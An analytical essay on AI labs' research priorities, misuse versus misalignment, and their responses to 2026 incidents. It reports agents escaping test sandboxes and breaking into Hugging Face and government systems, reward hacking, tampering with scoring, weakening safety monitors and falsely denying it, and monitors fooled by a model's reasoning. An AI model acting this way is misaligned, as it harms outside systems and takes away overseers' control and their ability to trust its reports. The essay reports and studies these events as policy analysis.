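Businesses also want products that strangers can't hijack. Delaney and colleagues expected robustness research to help companies sell AI for high-stakes work, and named surgery, driverless cars and the military as fields that need very reliable systems. A military contract may therefore increase robustness research at a lab that would have done much of it anyway for hospitals and car makers.

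California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. That gives lawyers a reason to avoid firm promises about problems that researchers can't yet solve, including many kinds of misalignment. But the European and Californian rules also require companies to address loss of control, which may explain some of the new provisions in their frameworks.

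AI models' growing ability to hack is probably the strongest alternative explanation for the labs' recent attention to cyber misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, in early 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and some of its runs cost less than $50.

### How experts rank the dangers

A lab's attention to misuse would look less like distortion if independent experts also considered misuse the greater danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

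Experts rated the risks they knew about by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses between 2025 and 2030. The table shows the average probability they gave to catastrophic harm. The middle column shows it if governments and companies add no new protections, and the last column shows it if they take practical, affordable measures.

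| Risk | No new protections | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The dangerous capabilities category is relevant to both misuse and misalignment, because it covers skills such as deception and hacking whether a criminal or a misaligned model uses them. Without that category, weapons and cyberattacks account for 21% and misalignment for 17%. The gap is small, and the uncertainty range for the 21% figure alone is 15% to 27.5%. Using these figures as weights in the earlier square-root model would give misuse about 60% of a lab's budget and misalignment 40%.

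That split is only an illustration, since the likelihood of a disaster doesn't determine how much research would help. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which protections work best. The experts who took part may also have been more worried than those who didn't, and they answered before Mythos appeared and before OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems. Still, their answers support spending heavily on misuse, but not treating misalignment as a minor concern.

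Scientists from companies, universities and government institutes reached a similar position when they met in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including China, contributed to the meeting's priorities. They called for work on the growing number of misuse incidents, on models that anyone can download, and on tests and controls for AI that resists oversight. Some contributors worked for frontier labs, so the list isn't independent of the companies' interests. But many had no connection with the Pentagon and still wanted more research on misuse alongside misalignment.

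## How priorities moved after AI agents escaped testing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without any malicious user involved. If ties to security agencies keep a lab focused on misuse, these break-ins should have changed its safety work very little, apart from stronger barriers around its models. The responses of the labs and the government therefore provide a rough before-and-after test of this idea.

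### The incidents and the first explanations

On 21 July OpenAI said models it was testing for hacking skill had left an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presented the escape as a sign of "serious cybersecurity risks". Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

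In September, OpenAI reported more cases, in which agents had entered Australian and American government databases after failing to complete their tasks, according to Higgins (2026) in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*. One was the June break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. By mid-October, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported.

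Higgins objects to calling such agents "rogue". He argues that OpenAI doesn't seem to have restricted them from entering outside servers, and that the word excuses the company. His objection is somewhat persuasive in Anthropic's cases, where the instructions set no limits on where the models could search. It is less persuasive in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had tried to keep those agents off the internet. According to OpenAI, one agent also described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" before the attack went ahead.

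### OpenAI's first repair

OpenAI had already treated its agents once as an ordinary security problem. On 5 July its security staff found that agents in a hacking test had taken control of an internal software service. The staff revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A day later agents had found another way to the internet, and by 11 July they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems, according to a technical report from OpenAI.

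The repair closed particular holes without addressing why the agents were looking for them. OpenAI later traced much of the behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

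(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that the model mainly responsible had cheated more and more during training, which sometimes rewarded the cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led responders to similar activity, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the July breach didn't understand what the messages meant. Critics expect security agencies to fix an intrusion but miss the behaviour behind it, and here the company's own staff made that mistake.

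### Barriers, monitoring and research into causes

The plan OpenAI published on 26 August lists 14 measures for securing its research computers, three for monitoring, 13 for alignment and four for responding to incidents. The count shows that OpenAI planned more than tighter security, though not what each measure cost. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published five days later, describes a similar mix.

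| Kind of response | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | More isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control of weights | No internet access in hacking tests by default, and new rules for outside testers |
| Monitoring | AI checks of written reasoning, with alerts to staff at any hour | A program that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person |
| Training | Rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken | Repair or removal of tasks that reward cheating |
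| Research into causes | Reviews of training records, and an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research | Experiments on the incidents and on reward hacking, and a planned METR review |
| Pauses at the end of August | Largest planned training run on hold | Some high-risk training tasks on hold |

METR and Redwood Research are independent organisations that study AI risks. OpenAI also moved staff to "security, safety, and alignment", but didn't say how many went to each.

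On 9 September, Anthropic's research led it to withdraw its July judgement of its own incidents, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems had installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Researchers restarted the model from points in the recorded run, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

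The researchers also showed pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the run, and these copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no single cause in their training. The company could have stopped investigating once it found the open internet connection if it had wanted only to close the security gap.

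Another experiment tested whether reward hacking could lead to such behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 training tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not misbehave as much. The result supports the idea that rewarding cheating on one task can make a model more dangerous on others. But every test was a simulation, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause of such behaviour.

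Anthropic and OpenAI had begun much of this work before July. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It had also tested models from six developers for misaligned behaviour before the July disclosures (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI says many of its alignment methods were in development well before the Hugging Face break-in. The incidents seem to have sped up research the labs were already doing, which is stronger evidence that the labs had not abandoned work on misalignment than that they changed course.

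Work on misuse also continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven kinds of harm, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. But attention to misuse doesn't guarantee good protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in an August risk report, in which it also assessed its own safety less favorably than it had in February.

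### Where the security staff came from

The clearest figure on staff reassignment comes from Anthropic and predates the disclosures. In early April the company's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and where necessary this took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer.

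This shift resembles the one that the crowding-out argument predicts, but it came about a month after Anthropic lost its Pentagon business. Anthropic said that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that the company's own use of agents had outgrown its controls. The engineers came from product work, and Anthropic doesn't report taking anyone from alignment research. Some of the new barriers, such as blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, would also hinder a misaligned model.

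OpenAI was expanding its military business while Anthropic was shut out of the Pentagon, yet the two companies responded similarly to their incidents. Whether a lab investigated misalignment therefore doesn't seem to have depended on having a defence contract. The comparison is limited, because both labs had other ties to the government and both had an embarrassing failure to explain.

Competition may have mattered more than ties to security agencies. The computer scientist Cal Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI used "increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic" and had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident". OpenAI was reportedly trying to match Mythos's reputation in cybersecurity. Security agencies value skill in cybersecurity, but so do the many businesses that need to find flaws in their own software.

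### The White House's response

In August the White House was working with the companies on unpublished safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" approach, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). Tucker added that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the testing framework published.

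That month, after the reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He also commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. The pact is evidence that loss of control had reached the president's agenda. But ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. CAISSI, the obvious body to do it, still had no permanent leader. Without monitoring, outsiders can't tell whether a company has responded with research into misalignment, stronger barriers or nothing.

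Another White House request affected misalignment testing more directly. Officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle. Because UK AISI's tests had exposed Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, the request is probably the clearest public case of an American security concern interfering with tests that could reveal misalignment. But it concerned the order in which governments saw the models, not the labs' own research, and UK AISI still tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

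In October the government learned that AI agents had misbehaved on its own websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. The incidents gave the agencies some reason of their own to fund prevention, though minor trouble on a website is much easier to ignore than an explosion in a missile silo.

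According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic published that report under the heading of alignment but also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A company can restrict access in days, while its researchers take months to find out why a model misbehaved, so the first visible response will usually be new limits on access.

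### Loss of control in Congress

Some members of Congress asked about the models' behaviour as well as the failed barriers. Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter complaining that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the instructions it gave the models and what their reasoning showed. The letter also asked whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident would cover both security and misalignment. It would include unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no harm resulted. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require labs to be able to slow or shut down advanced models in an emergency. A shutdown switch is useful whatever the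 cause of the emergency, but a lab could install one without learning anything about misalignment. Moran also proposed requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days.

California lawmakers had already addressed loss of control in SB 53 before the incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal law that predates the July disclosures, listed it beside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The advocacy group ARI also counts it among the areas with "a clear national security nexus". The incidents gave supporters of such rules real examples of the risk.

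In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American non-profit, objected that OpenAI's proposal depended on ways of measuring loss of control that did not yet exist. Developing them and training qualified assessors would take years. If Congress passed a law before then, companies might find it easiest to comply with the parts about hacking and stolen weights, which already have tests and standards.

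### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed too. The timing alone doesn't prove that the break-ins prompted the letter, since people had other reasons to worry about AI that builds better AI.

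Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is the part most relevant to misalignment, because a misaligned model could introduce faults into its successor even without an attacker.

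Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI publicly backed the September call for a slowdown, according to Axios. All three companies have large defence customers. David Sacks, the White House adviser, dismissed the detailed November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. These responses don't fit a simple account in which officials set the labs' priorities, although the executives gave up little by supporting a slowdown as long as no law required them to act.

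### Containing agents and controlling them

The incidents may have brought misalignment into national security policy, or officials and companies may have recast them as a security problem that stronger barriers would solve. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a reason to worry about the second possibility. Verma argues that labs moved quickly to lock their systems down, but their ability to detect loss of control, which both containment and control depend on, has not kept pace with what AI can do.

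Anthropic's results support her argument. The company tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. A monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Searching old records was also difficult. The first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed an incident from January. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

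OpenAI's results are more encouraging. The company says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. But its researchers improved the monitors knowing what had happened, and a future model might misbehave in a way they have not seen.

The labs' work fits the first reading better because the labs studied the models' motives and changed their training, as well as building barriers. The White House's known actions fit the second better because they mostly concern testing, access and secrecy, though its unpublished measures could change that judgement.

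A few months is too short to show whether the labs' priorities have changed permanently. Companies react to any public failure, and neither lab has published a budget that would show whether alignment research kept its extra resources. OpenAI also says it tightened its safeguards partly because of its forthcoming Astra model, so it might have done some of the same work without the break-in. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for only eight weeks, with an option to extend.

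Stronger monitoring had not solved the problem by autumn. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.
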